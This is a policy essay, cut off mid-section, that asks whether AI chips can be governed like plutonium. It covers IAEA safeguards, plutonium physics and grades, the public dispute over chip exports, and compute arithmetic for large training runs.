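# Danger in the Material or in the Use: Comparing AI Chips with Plutonium

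## What is being compared, and why does it matter to an inspector?

Plutonium is a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear reactors when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons. It is a fissile material, meaning that it can sustain a fast nuclear chain reaction, and a few kilograms are enough for a bomb. The other important fissile material is highly enriched uranium, in which engineers have raised the share of the isotope that splits most readily. Reactors can also burn plutonium as fuel, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does not ban it. Instead, member states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in Vienna that reports to the United Nations, uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each state declares how much material it has and where, inspectors measure it, and the state must explain any discrepancy.

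An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does many multiplications and additions in parallel. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed to draw images in video games. The largest maker is the American company Nvidia. AI developers need these chips in large numbers, and some researchers and executives want governments to control the chips much as they control bomb material.

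An obvious objection to comparing AI chips with plutonium is that plutonium is bomb material in anybody's hands, while a GPU is a fast calculator. Whether that objection defeats the comparison matters in practice as well as in philosophy. An agreement to forbid some kind of AI work would be worth little unless inspectors could check it, and what they would find in the building is chips.

### What the chips do

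An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with a recipe for combining them with an input, such as a question, to produce an output, such as an answer. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The chips run examples through the model, compare its output with the data, shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model on new inputs, as when a chatbot answers a question.

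Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions. Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting these operations. Suppose 10,000 chips each do 10^15 operations a second (a round figure, for illustration) and run at full speed for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. The total is 10^4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 8.6 × 10^25 operations. Real runs do fewer operations than this because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

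That total does not show what the operations were for. The same 10,000 chips could have spent the hundred days simulating molecules or processing seismic surveys for an oil company. The kind of computation a chip is running at a given time is called its workload.

Weights are also far easier to move than chips because they are a file. Once training ends, the owner can copy them and run them on chips elsewhere, so the product people fear may be in a different country from the machines that made it.

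### Danger in the thing and danger in the use

A live artillery shell buried in a farmer's field is a hazard in itself, because it is dangerous whatever its owner intends. A delivery van is a use-dependent hazard, meaning that it is dangerous only when somebody puts it to certain uses. It can carry bread every morning for ten years, but a driver could also steer it into a crowd.

Whether a danger lies in the material or in the use affects how much an inspector can conclude from finding the object. Police who find a live shell in a garage know at once that something is wrong, whatever the owner intended. Finding a van there gives them no reason for suspicion. The distinction doesn't measure how bad the harm is, since a van can kill more people than a shell can.

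Plutonium is the usual example of a material that is hazardous in itself, though it becomes a bomb only through people who want one and know how to build it. A single GPU looks more like a van, which is dangerous only if someone uses it to do harm. It's less clear how to classify ten thousand GPUs wired together, and much of the public argument about chips, conducted mostly in slogans, is about that question.

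### The public dispute

The most developed case for the comparison comes from Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) set the goal "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". The three argue that states kept weapons of mass destruction rare by restricting the inputs that are hardest to get: fissile material for nuclear weapons, precursor chemicals for chemical ones, and biological agents for biological ones. Computing power is such an input for AI, they say, because it largely determines what a model can do, much as the quantity of fissile material affects a bomb's yield. Officials can keep track of chips because, unlike algorithms and data, they are physical objects.

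They build on this with a scheme that copies nuclear export control quite closely. They point to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting states coordinate their controls on enriched uranium and plutonium, track shipments, and measure quantities before and after transit. They want chip sellers to apply for a licence that identifies the chips and the recipient. Enforcement officers would visit in person, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that declared chips remain on site. Officials would verify the decommissioning of any chip that an owner reports as dead. A chip in unauthorised hands would bring fines, criminal charges or a ban on further shipments. The scheme targets terrorist groups and small pariah states.

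An officer in this scheme only has to check whether a chip is at its recorded location, not what it is computing. But for rivals such as the United States and China, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a standoff in which each state deters the other's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They want states to distinguish destabilising AI projects from data centres that merely run consumer services, so that nobody attacks the consumer services by mistake. Location records don't help with that. The paper therefore relies on a chip's location in one chapter and on its use in another, and only tracking location has a close nuclear precedent.

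Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a blunter comparison. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, he said of the US decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) has a longer version, in which the seller also brags that Boeing made the casings. Amodei repeated the comparison in a 20,000-word essay, which Fortune (2026) dated to 26 January.

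Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* makes the target of the joke clearer. In it, he answers people who defend chip sales by arguing that spreading American technology around the world lets America win. His own argument is about timing. He calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI, thinks China is several years behind in making frontier chips in large numbers, and expects the critical period to fall within those years.

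So he objects to a sale to a particular buyer at a particular moment. In the same essay he supports supplying AI to the defence and intelligence agencies of democracies, which run it on the same sort of chip. The nuclear weapon in his comparison stands for how much damage he expects from the buyer, not for any property of the chip, so an inspector could not use it to tell a dangerous chip from a harmless one.

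Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, took the analogy as a description of the chip and called it "stupid" when he spoke to a Stanford course in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*, he said that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his own children, which he would not do with atomic bombs. That is a good argument against the view that a GPU is itself a hazard, but neither Amodei nor Hendrycks and colleagues had claimed that. Although a billion graphics cards are harmless, a warehouse full of AI chips may not be.

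The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel pressed him harder in April 2026. Saying he was playing devil's advocate, Patel argued that enriched uranium also has good and bad uses, yet the United States still does not want to send it abroad. Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview, a model it was holding back because, by its account, the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Patel worried that more chips would let China train an equivalent model sooner and run more copies of it at once, and that a million automated hackers would be worse than a thousand.

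Huang called it a "lousy analogy" and gave two reasons. One was that China can make chips itself and already has plenty. This bears on whether export controls work, but not on the nature of the hazard, since enriched uranium is no safer in a country that enriches its own. His other reason does concern the hazard. By Patel's logic, he said, one might as well restrict microprocessors, memory chips and electricity, all of which powerful AI also needs. If contributing to a dangerous use is enough to make a thing dangerous, it's hard to see where the list ends. Patel replied that the United States does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory chips. This shows that governments can end the list somewhere, but not that they end it in the right place.

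Huang would rather govern what people do with AI. He told Patel that American and Chinese researchers should talk and try to agree on what not to use it for. In September 2026, Jake Roach reported in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* that Huang said laboratories should close if their experiments are unsafe and cited civil and criminal liability over rogue AI agents, though he also called the frontier laboratories' fears a "distraction". His position is consistent for someone who sells a general-purpose product, but it makes the inspector's job harder, because an inspector can't tell from a chip on a shelf what people will do with it.

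Both men have a financial interest in the question. Nvidia earns more if it can sell to China, and Huang complained to Patel that the restrictions serve one company's interests. Yet Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) describes Nvidia as a major investor in Amodei's firm, so Amodei was criticising one of his own backers. The arguments should be judged separately from either man's motives.

### The analogy in research

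The same comparison appears in the academic literature. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history or policy for lessons about AI. She searched scholarly databases and the web by keyword, and kept only works that engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI. Because she selected works that use the analogy, the count doesn't measure how common it is in writing on AI governance as a whole. She judges that nuclear models appear dominant in proposals about global catastrophe and international security.

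She sorts the works by the problem they address. Some draw on the 1940s, when scientists tried to keep fission research secret and diplomats discussed putting atomic energy under international control. Others borrow from Cold War strategy, and a large group takes the IAEA and the arms-control treaties as models for new institutions. The newest works look at domestic rules on reactor safety and accident liability.

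Hatz lists the standard objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology. Software is hard to detect. Private companies lead AI development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced a shared view of the danger.

She replies that much of the literature doesn't depend on the two things being alike. The vocabulary of deterrence theory works even where the conditions differ. Past failures are useful too. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and according to one of the works she reviews, it did so because the plan looked like a way to preserve American dominance. And because statesmen once discussed such plans seriously, equally bold proposals for AI are easier to raise.

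This is a fair defence of the analogy for historians and strategists, but it is much less useful to an inspector, who wants to borrow methods. A method for finding plutonium works on chips only if chips share the property it detects. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, leading advocates of governing AI through its hardware, concede that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear counterpart.

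### What has the inspector learned?

When the object turns up, what does anybody know that they didn't know before? Probability gives a way to put this exactly. Whatever odds an inspector gave beforehand that a site is doing forbidden work, the find changes them by one ratio:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the find if the site is guilty ÷ chance of the find if it is innocent)

Suppose an inspector puts the chance of a weapons effort at 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. (All the numbers here are invented.) She then finds plutonium that the state never declared. The failure to declare is already a breach, but she still has to judge whether a weapons effort lies behind it. Suppose she would make such a find at 90% of sites with a weapons effort and at 1% of sites without one, where the cause would be a bookkeeping error or a forgotten laboratory sample. The find is then 90 times as likely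 if there is a weapons effort, so the odds rise to 90 to 99, a probability of about 48%.

Now suppose the inspector finds AI chips in a data centre. A site that trains forbidden models certainly has them, but so do perhaps 95% of innocent data centres. Chips are therefore about 1.05 times as likely to be found at a forbidden site as at an innocent one. Finding them raises her estimate that the site trains forbidden models from 1% to slightly more than 1%.

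A registration rule changes this calculation without changing the chip. Suppose that states require every owner to declare AI chips, that 98% of innocent owners comply, and that half of the cheats keep undeclared chips. A cheat is then 25 times as likely as an innocent owner to have undeclared chips (0.5 against 0.02), so finding them raises the probability of cheating from 1% to about 20%. The licensing scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues would give inspectors this advantage. But a cheat can easily avoid detection this way by declaring all his chips and doing the forbidden work on them. The probability is then back at 1% unless the inspector can find out what the chips compute.

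Failing to find chips is also hard to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, which seems plausible for very large ones because of the land, power and cooling they need. A few racks in an office basement are harder to spot, and they give off no radiation for a detector to pick up. Timing matters too, because a training run can end with every chip still in its rack and the accounts in order, whereas plutonium taken from a store still exists somewhere and leaves a shortfall that alerts inspectors. An inspector who arrives a week after a training run may find the machines running a translation service, while a copy of the weights is in use in another country.

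## What makes plutonium dangerous in itself, and where does that description fail?

An owner can give an innocent explanation for a rack of chips much more easily than for a few kilograms of plutonium. Plutonium can be made into a bomb whatever its owner planned to do with it, and it emits radiation that identifies it even if he lies. Both facts follow from the physics of its atomic nucleus.

### Critical mass

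When a neutron strikes a plutonium nucleus, the nucleus can split, or fission, releasing energy and about three new neutrons. Nearly all of these either split another nucleus or escape through the surface of the metal. If on average one of the three causes another fission, the reaction runs at a steady rate, but if two do, the number of fissions doubles with each generation. A generation in solid plutonium lasts roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so 80 doublings take less than a millionth of a second and bring the number of fissions to about 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of plutonium.

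Whether plutonium sustains a chain reaction depends mainly on the size of the piece. In a small ball, most neutrons reach the surface before they split an atom. In a larger one they have more metal to cross, so more of them split atoms. The critical mass is the smallest amount in which the reaction keeps itself going. *Explosive Properties of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* (Mark, von Hippel and Lyman, 2009) gives the standard public figures. It reprints a 1993 article by J. Carson Mark, with an appendix by Frank von Hippel and Edwin Lyman. Mark ran the theoretical division of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos from 1947 to 1972.

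According to Mark, a bare ball of plutonium-239, the isotope (variety of the element) that bomb-makers prefer, needs a mass of about 10 kg to sustain a chain reaction when the metal is in its densest form. Such a ball is about 10 cm across, the size of a grapefruit. A less dense form of the metal needs about 15 kg. Surrounding the ball with a material that reflects neutrons back into it cuts the mass needed roughly in half. A bare ball of weapons-grade uranium needs 52 kg.

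Plutonium-240 counts as fissile material if the term covers anything that sustains a fast chain reaction. Physicists often use "fissile" more narrowly, for isotopes that neutrons of any speed can split. Only fast neutrons readily split plutonium-240, but the neutrons in a lump of metal are fast. Mark puts the bare critical mass of plutonium-240 at 40 kg, less than that of weapons-grade uranium, and concludes that plutonium metal of any isotopic mixture could go critical.

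### Direct-use material

The current (2022) edition of the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary uses this physics to classify nuclear material. It defines direct use material as material that can go into a nuclear explosive "without transmutation or further enrichment". Transmutation changes one kind of nucleus into another, as happens to uranium in a reactor. Engineers usually enrich uranium in centrifuges. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium need neither step. Natural uranium and the low-enriched uranium in ordinary power reactors need one or the other, so the IAEA classes them as indirect use material.

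This classification does not depend on the owner's plans. Plutonium powder at a fuel factory is direct use material, and so is the plutonium still inside spent fuel, the used fuel that operators take out of a reactor.

The IAEA sets a significant quantity for each nuclear material, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kg, compared with 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency warns against confusing these amounts with critical masses, because they include material a bomb-maker would lose in processing. A bomb can contain less than 8 kg of plutonium; according to Mark and his co-authors, the first American test device, in July 1945, reportedly contained 6.1 kg.

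The IAEA also estimates a conversion time, meaning how long it takes to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb:

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide or other pure compounds, fresh mixed plutonium-uranium fuel, scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months |

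Spent fuel takes longer because it is full of fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split nuclei, and somebody has to chemically separate the plutonium from them. Much of the argument about civil plutonium concerns this separation, called reprocessing, because it moves the material from the third row of the table to the second.

The IAEA's estimates assume that the owner already has the factories, has tested the processes and has finished every non-nuclear part of the bomb. They leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon. A thief with plutonium metal but no laboratory would not have bomb parts in ten days.

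Calling plutonium "dangerous in itself" reflects a decision as well as a physical fact. The IAEA designed its inspection criteria on the premise that it cannot rule out the necessary skills and equipment in any state, whatever it knows about that state. This is reasonable because an owner could prepare all the other parts of a weapon in advance, practising on substitute metals instead of plutonium, and nuclear inspectors might see nothing. Plutonium is the part that is hard to get and hard to hide, so inspectors watch it as though everything else were ready. A live shell in a garage is dangerous without any such assumption because it is a finished weapon. Plutonium is one step short of that, though much closer to a weapon than uranium ore is.

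### Radiation as a marker

All plutonium is radioactive, and its owner can't change how fast its nuclei decay by melting the metal, alloying it or turning it into powder. Each isotope also emits gamma rays, a penetrating kind of light, at its own fixed energies. For example, some of plutonium-239's gamma rays have energies near 414 kiloelectronvolts. A detector that sorts gamma rays by energy can therefore show that a sealed can holds plutonium, and the relative intensities at different energies give the proportions of the isotopes.

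Neutron and heat emissions are further evidence, because they differ enormously between isotopes. The figures below are from Mark and colleagues.

| Isotope | Half-life (years) | Bare critical mass (kg) | Neutrons per gram per second | Heat (watts per kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-238 | 87.7 | 10 | 2,600 | 560 |
| Plutonium-239 | 24,100 | 10 | 0.022 | 1.9 |
| Plutonium-240 | 6,560 | 40 | 910 | 6.8 |
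| Plutonium-241 | 14.4 | 10 | 0.049 | 4.2 |
| Plutonium-242 | 376,000 | 100 | 1,700 | 0.1 |

Gram for gram, plutonium-240 emits about 40,000 times as many neutrons as plutonium-239, so even a small fraction of it emits most of the neutrons in a sample. Eight kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium emit roughly half a million neutrons a second, and the same mass of plutonium from a power reactor emits nearly three million. A neutron count alone can't distinguish a large amount of weapons-grade plutonium from a small amount of power-reactor plutonium, so inspectors also measure gamma rays.

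An analyst can estimate when plutonium was last purified by comparing the amounts of plutonium-241 and americium-241 in it. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, which is absent from freshly separated plutonium and then builds up at a known rate.

In the early 1990s, North Korea declared 90 grams of separated plutonium to the IAEA. The IAEA suspected that the true figure was higher and asked for samples and measurements from the reprocessing plant and its waste. North Korea refused some of these requests. According to a chapter by Sharon Squassoni and Malte Göttsche in Göttsche and Glaser's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, the measurements that inspectors did take confirmed the suspicion.

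Identifying plutonium by its gamma rays has limits. Lead and other heavy materials can block the rays, so inspectors may also have to check for shielding. Neutrons pass through lead more easily, and American and Russian inspectors used neutron detectors for years under New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in 2026. Identification also doesn't prove that the plutonium belongs where it is. One trick the IAEA lists is borrowing material from another site to fill a gap during an inspection. The instrument does establish that the can holds plutonium of a certain composition, which is already a lot for an inspector because the result doesn't depend on anybody's honesty.

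### The plutonium that nobody wants for bombs

The rule that all plutonium is dangerous is too broad. The IAEA does not count plutonium containing 80% or more of the isotope plutonium-238 as direct use material, and it does not apply its 8 kg figure to such plutonium.

The table of isotopes shows that plutonium-238 has a bare critical mass of about 10 kg, the same as plutonium-239, so it can't be exempt because it is unable to sustain a chain reaction. But it produces far more heat. Eight kilograms of plutonium-238 would give off about 4.5 kilowatts, more than most electric kettles, whereas 8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium gives off about 18 watts. The usual explanation for the exemption is that nobody could build a practical bomb around something so hot.

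Space engineers use the same heat to generate electricity where sunlight is too weak or too unreliable, as on the two Voyager probes and the Mars rover Curiosity. Plutonium-238 has a half-life of 88 years, so the fuel launched with the Voyagers in 1977 still gives about two-thirds of its original heat.

The exemption depends on the plutonium's composition, not on whether its use is peaceful. Weapons-grade plutonium would not be exempt even if a state used it to fuel a spacecraft, and the IAEA would not count plutonium-238 as direct-use material even if a state kept it in a weapons laboratory. An inspector can use instruments to check whether plutonium-238 makes up at least 80% of the material.

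Even here the exemption is not automatic. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Exemption from IAEA safeguards*, the American government may ask the IAEA to release such plutonium from safeguards, within limits on quantity. It may also request the release of nuclear material "used in nonnuclear activities", an exemption that depends on use. The law on nuclear material thus already uses both kinds of test, although it relies mainly on the physical one.

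### Is reactor-grade plutonium bomb material?

A harder case is the plutonium that ordinary power reactors make. Plutonium-239 forms first, and if the fuel stays in the reactor, some of that plutonium absorbs more neutrons and becomes plutonium-240, 241 and 242. A weapons programme takes its fuel out early, while a power company leaves it in for years to get the energy out. Weapons-grade plutonium is about 94% plutonium-239 and 6% plutonium-240. Mark and colleagues give typical power-reactor plutonium as about 60% plutonium-239 and 24% plutonium-240.

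The extra isotopes in reactor-grade plutonium make a bomb harder to build in three ways. Plutonium-240 emits stray neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early and so shrink the explosion. Reactor-grade plutonium also gives off more heat, about 10.5 watts per kilogram against 2.3 for weapons-grade, and exposes the people handling it to more radiation.

Mark argued that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in weapons, contrary to what some people infer, because a chain reaction that starts early makes the explosion smaller but not harmless. He estimated that a 1945-type design, meant to yield the equivalent of 20,000 tons of TNT, would still yield about 500 tons in the worst case. Severe damage would then reach a third to half a mile from the explosion, instead of about a mile. He concluded that plutonium is potentially explosive however long the fuel has been in the reactor, and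 that the need for safeguards "applies essentially equally to all grades".

American government bodies have said the same, more bluntly. The US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) holds that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can make a weapon, though not all are equally convenient. It places the disadvantages mainly in design, fabrication and handling, and less in how well the finished weapon would work. The US National Academy of Sciences had already judged in 1994 that the difficulties were "not prohibitive", in a passage reprinted in *Nuclear Weapons* by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (CCNR), a campaign group. CCNR also reproduces the verdict "All plutonium is good plutonium; some is better than other" from a Sandia National Laboratories team assigned to look for ways somebody might misuse surplus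 plutonium.

These statements come from one government and its advisers, so they are not fully independent, and much of the evidence behind them is secret. The Department of Energy's text comes from a report by its own arms-control office, which had good reason to take theft seriously. But nuclear weapons designers wrote or informed the statements, and designers have little professional reason to exaggerate what an amateur could do.

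The dissenters are mostly supporters of nuclear power. George Stanford, an American reactor physicist, argues in the Science Council for Global Initiatives' *Bombs, Reprocessing and Reactor Grade Plutonium* that the worry is "overblown". He traces it partly to Mark's article and partly to a 1962 American test of a device that used reactor-grade plutonium. He also defends a 2006 US reprocessing plan, arguing that the plutonium would always stay mixed with other elements that make it useless for weapons "without further processing". That qualification weakens his defense considerably, because the IAEA estimates that plutonium in fresh mixtures and impure scrap can be converted into weapon components in one to three weeks.

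Alexander DeVolpi, also a physicist, complains in *Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that campaigners quote Mark selectively, and holds that such weapons would be inferior and difficult to make. But he also calls Mark's paper definitive, so its unequivocal conclusions are awkward for him.

Most of this dispute is about how attractive reactor-grade plutonium is for weapons. A state with a choice has reason to avoid material that is "inferior and difficult," but a state without one may use it anyway. *Reactor Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (Jones, 2018) makes roughly this argument and rejects any stark division between usable weapon-grade and unusable reactor-grade material. That possibility is enough to concern an inspector. The IAEA sets the same significant quantity for both grades, and the evidence supports this.

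### Civil plutonium

Most of the world's separated plutonium is not in weapons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, estimates that the world had about 570 tonnes at the start of 2025. According to its report *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), about 140 tonnes of this is in weapons or available for weapons use.

Much of the rest was originally meant for reactor fuel, a use that hasn't fully developed as planned. After a reprocessing plant separates plutonium from spent fuel, a fuel factory can blend it with uranium to make mixed-oxide fuel, or MOX, for ordinary reactors. Russia and India also want plutonium for breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they burn.

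States that hold civil plutonium report it every year in letters to the IAEA, which publishes them in a series, the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies*. Reporting is voluntary. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) adds up the latest full set, which covers 31 December 2024:

| Owner | Separated plutonium declared as civil (tonnes) |
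|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 116.8 |
| France | 99.25 |
| Russia | 66.1 |
| United States | 49.4 |
| Japan | 44.4 |

The declared total was about 379 tonnes, about five tonnes more than a year earlier. That is more than 47,000 significant quantities of 8 kg each. Only about 146 tonnes was under international safeguards. China last reported in 2016, when it declared 40.9 kg.

Japan, the only large holder without nuclear weapons, still owned about 44.4 tonnes of plutonium at the end of 2025, with 9.9 tonnes in Japan and the rest abroad (Japan Atomic Energy Commission, 2026). It neither separated nor consumed any at home that year. But a factory in France turned about 1.3 tonnes of Japanese plutonium into MOX fuel for two reactors at Takahama, and the industry body JAIF reports that the fuel has arrived in Japan. The plutonium came from spent fuel that Japanese utilities had sent to Europe for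 reprocessing. It amounts to about 160 significant quantities by the IAEA's measure, but its owner intends to use it to make electricity.

### Is there a hard line between civil and military work?

A popular argument against comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use" and AI has none. Klyman and Piliero (2024) make this argument in *AI and the A-bomb*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. As evidence, they cite enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing plutonium, which they describe as unique to bomb-making.

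It is wrong to say that reprocessing has no peaceful use. France reprocesses spent fuel from its power stations, and the fuel bound for the Takahama power station in Japan is a peaceful product of reprocessing. Bomb-grade uranium also has some civil use, since the United States burns it in some research reactors, according to IPFM.

They are right that a country doesn't need reprocessing to have nuclear power. They observe that reactors can run safely without it, and that the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries which aim to supply fuel and keep the sensitive technology out. Critics go further, and Stanford quotes the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, as saying that reprocessing is expensive and makes waste harder to dispose of. Reprocessing may be a wasteful mistake and still have a peaceful purpose. If an inspector treated every reprocessing plant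 as proof of a bomb programme, he would have to accuse Japan.

A weaker version of their claim still holds. Only a few countries separate plutonium, a step that removes the radioactive barrier protecting spent fuel and cuts the conversion time from months to weeks. Squassoni and Göttsche observe that most countries under full safeguards have neither bomb-usable stocks nor the plants to make them, and that the risk rises once a country acquires such plants. Inspectors can therefore focus on reprocessing plants without settling why the owners built them.

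The grade of plutonium also does not separate civil from military material. Breeder reactors are usually civil, but the uranium blanket around the core produces plutonium that is about 96% plutonium-239, purer than weapons-grade plutonium. Conversely, India holds an estimated 10 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium, nearly all of it outside safeguards.

### Who holds it, and what for

Governments can reclassify plutonium as military or civil without changing the material. According to IPFM, most of the 49.4 tonnes that the United States declares as civil is still in weapon components. Washington has said that it doesn't need this plutonium for weapons, and in May 2025 it dropped its plan to dilute and bury the surplus and offered it to industry. France, by contrast, says that it will use plutonium it removed from warheads in the 1990s for new weapons if necessary.

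The law permits such differences because only states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose what to offer for inspection. Under its agreement with the IAEA, the UK may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for reasons of national security if it notifies the agency (UK government, 2018). India, which never joined the treaty, accepts inspection only at particular sites. The odd result, Squassoni and Göttsche note, is that most of the material is in the countries with the least monitoring.

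Plutonium's danger comes from the material itself, and so does the exception for plutonium-238. But whether anyone has broken a rule depends on who owns the plutonium and what they have declared.

Suppose Japan, Britain and India each have an identical, undeclared can containing 8 kg of plutonium oxide. A detector would give the same reading for all three. In Japan the can would be a serious breach, and the IAEA would want to know what else had not been declared. In Britain it might belong to the weapons programme, which has no duty to declare it. In India it would probably be in a building that IAEA inspectors have no right to enter.

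## Does a chip's danger depend only on what it computes?

An AI chip is several steps further from harm than a can of plutonium. Its owner has to connect it to thousands of others, supply a program and data, train a model, run it, and do something harmful with the results. Most of these steps do not change the hardware.

### From chip to harm

Meta published a lot about how it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights that it released in 2024. It used the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Nvidia advertises the H100 for training models, running chatbots, sequencing genomes and scientific simulation, so an observer who knows only that a chip is an H100 knows little about what it is used for.

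The next step is a cluster, meaning many chips wired together to share one job. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s, eight to a server, in a cluster of about 24,000. Each can draw 700 watts, so the chips used for training could draw more than 11 megawatts, not counting cooling. This is the step that outsiders can see, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists this visibility among the reasons for governing AI through its hardware. But a company might put up much the same building to run a popular chatbot.

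The developer then loads a program and data, which can be quick. In Nvidia's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)*, a recipe for test runs of the same model, the user starts the job by typing one line that gives the model size, the number format and the number of servers.

What a model can do depends heavily on its training data. About half of Meta's training text was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, and the rest was computer code and text in various languages. Adding a little high-quality mathematics and code at the end of training raised the score of Meta's smallest model on a test of school mathematics by 24%, but did almost nothing for the largest model. Leaving text out can make a model safer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the training data gives a model safeguards that resist later tampering. Two developers could therefore do the same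 number of operations on identical chips and end up with models of very different danger. In either case, an observer in the machine hall would notice heat and network traffic, as with any heavy job.

A training run produces a model's weights. Notebookcheck reports that Llama 3.1 405B is 750 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a portable drive. The run does not use up the chips.

Running the finished model takes far less hardware. Meta needed more than 16,000 chips to train it, but Nvidia says the model fits on a single server with eight H200s, the H100's successor.

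Finally, a chip's danger also depends on what people do with its output. Suppose two people ask a model to find security flaws in the same banking software, one to repair them and the other to steal money. The chips do the same multiplications for both.

### A run of 10^26 operations

Training takes by far the most computation of these steps, so it gives an inspector the most time to notice something. California's 2025 law on frontier AI models applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed that threshold by 2030.

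The first thing to settle is how fast an H100 works. Nvidia's product page lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with an asterisk. That figure assumes that half the numbers in the calculation are zeros, which the chip can skip. Ordinary training doesn't offer this shortcut, and Nvidia's own training recipe uses 989 trillion, or about 10^15. If the chip achieves 35% of that on average, the sum is:

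- 989 × 10^12 × 0.35 ≈ 3.46 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each chip
- 10^26 ÷ (3.46 × 10^14) ≈ 2.89 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 9,150 chip-years
- 2.89 × 10^11 ÷ 7.78 × 10^6 (the seconds in 90 days) ≈ 37,200 chips

A single H100 would thus need about 9,000 years, and 37,000 of them would need three months.

The assumed 35% is realistic. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours for its 405B model, according to its figures reproduced on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page. It budgeted 3.8 × 10^25 operations for that model, so each chip averaged about 342 trillion operations a second, or 35% of its peak. Meta reports 38–43% for the run's main configurations. Interruptions and work outside the main run could explain the difference.

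Other developers have done better and worse. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% on the B300, a newer Nvidia chip, once the run had stabilized, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. *Deep Ignorance* reports 56% for a small run on 128 H100s. The table applies some of these shares to the same H100 calculation.

| Share of peak speed | Where the share comes from | H100s needed for 10^26 operations in 90 days |
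|---|---|---|
| 21% | *Beam Model Technical Report*, steady running | 62,000 |
| 35% | Llama 3.1 405B, from total chip-hours | 37,000 |
| 41% | Llama 3.1 405B, on 16,384 chips | 32,000 |
| 54% | Nvidia's short test on 2,304 chips | 24,000 |

Nvidia's figure probably overstates performance, since its test lasts only 50 training steps and uses made-up data. Even so, an inspector who has counted the chips exactly could be wrong by a factor of two or more about how large a model they could train in a season. The chip's generation also matters. A B300 peaks at 2,250 trillion operations a second, so even at 21% of that, about 27,000 of them would be enough.

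The same 37,000 H100s could run a chatbot for the 90 days. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that H100s running an openly available Chinese model wrote 22,300 tokens (fragments of words) per second for each eight-chip server. If half of the 4,600 servers wrote answers while the other half read the questions, they would write about 50 million tokens a second, or nearly 40 million words. The chips could also forecast the weather. Nvidia advertises the H100's speed at the fast Fourier transform, a calculation that some global weather models rely on.

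### How much warning would there be?

A forbidden training job can start within minutes but takes about three months to run. On timing alone, the cluster is closer to low-enriched uranium (conversion time 3–12 months) than to plutonium metal (7–10 days).

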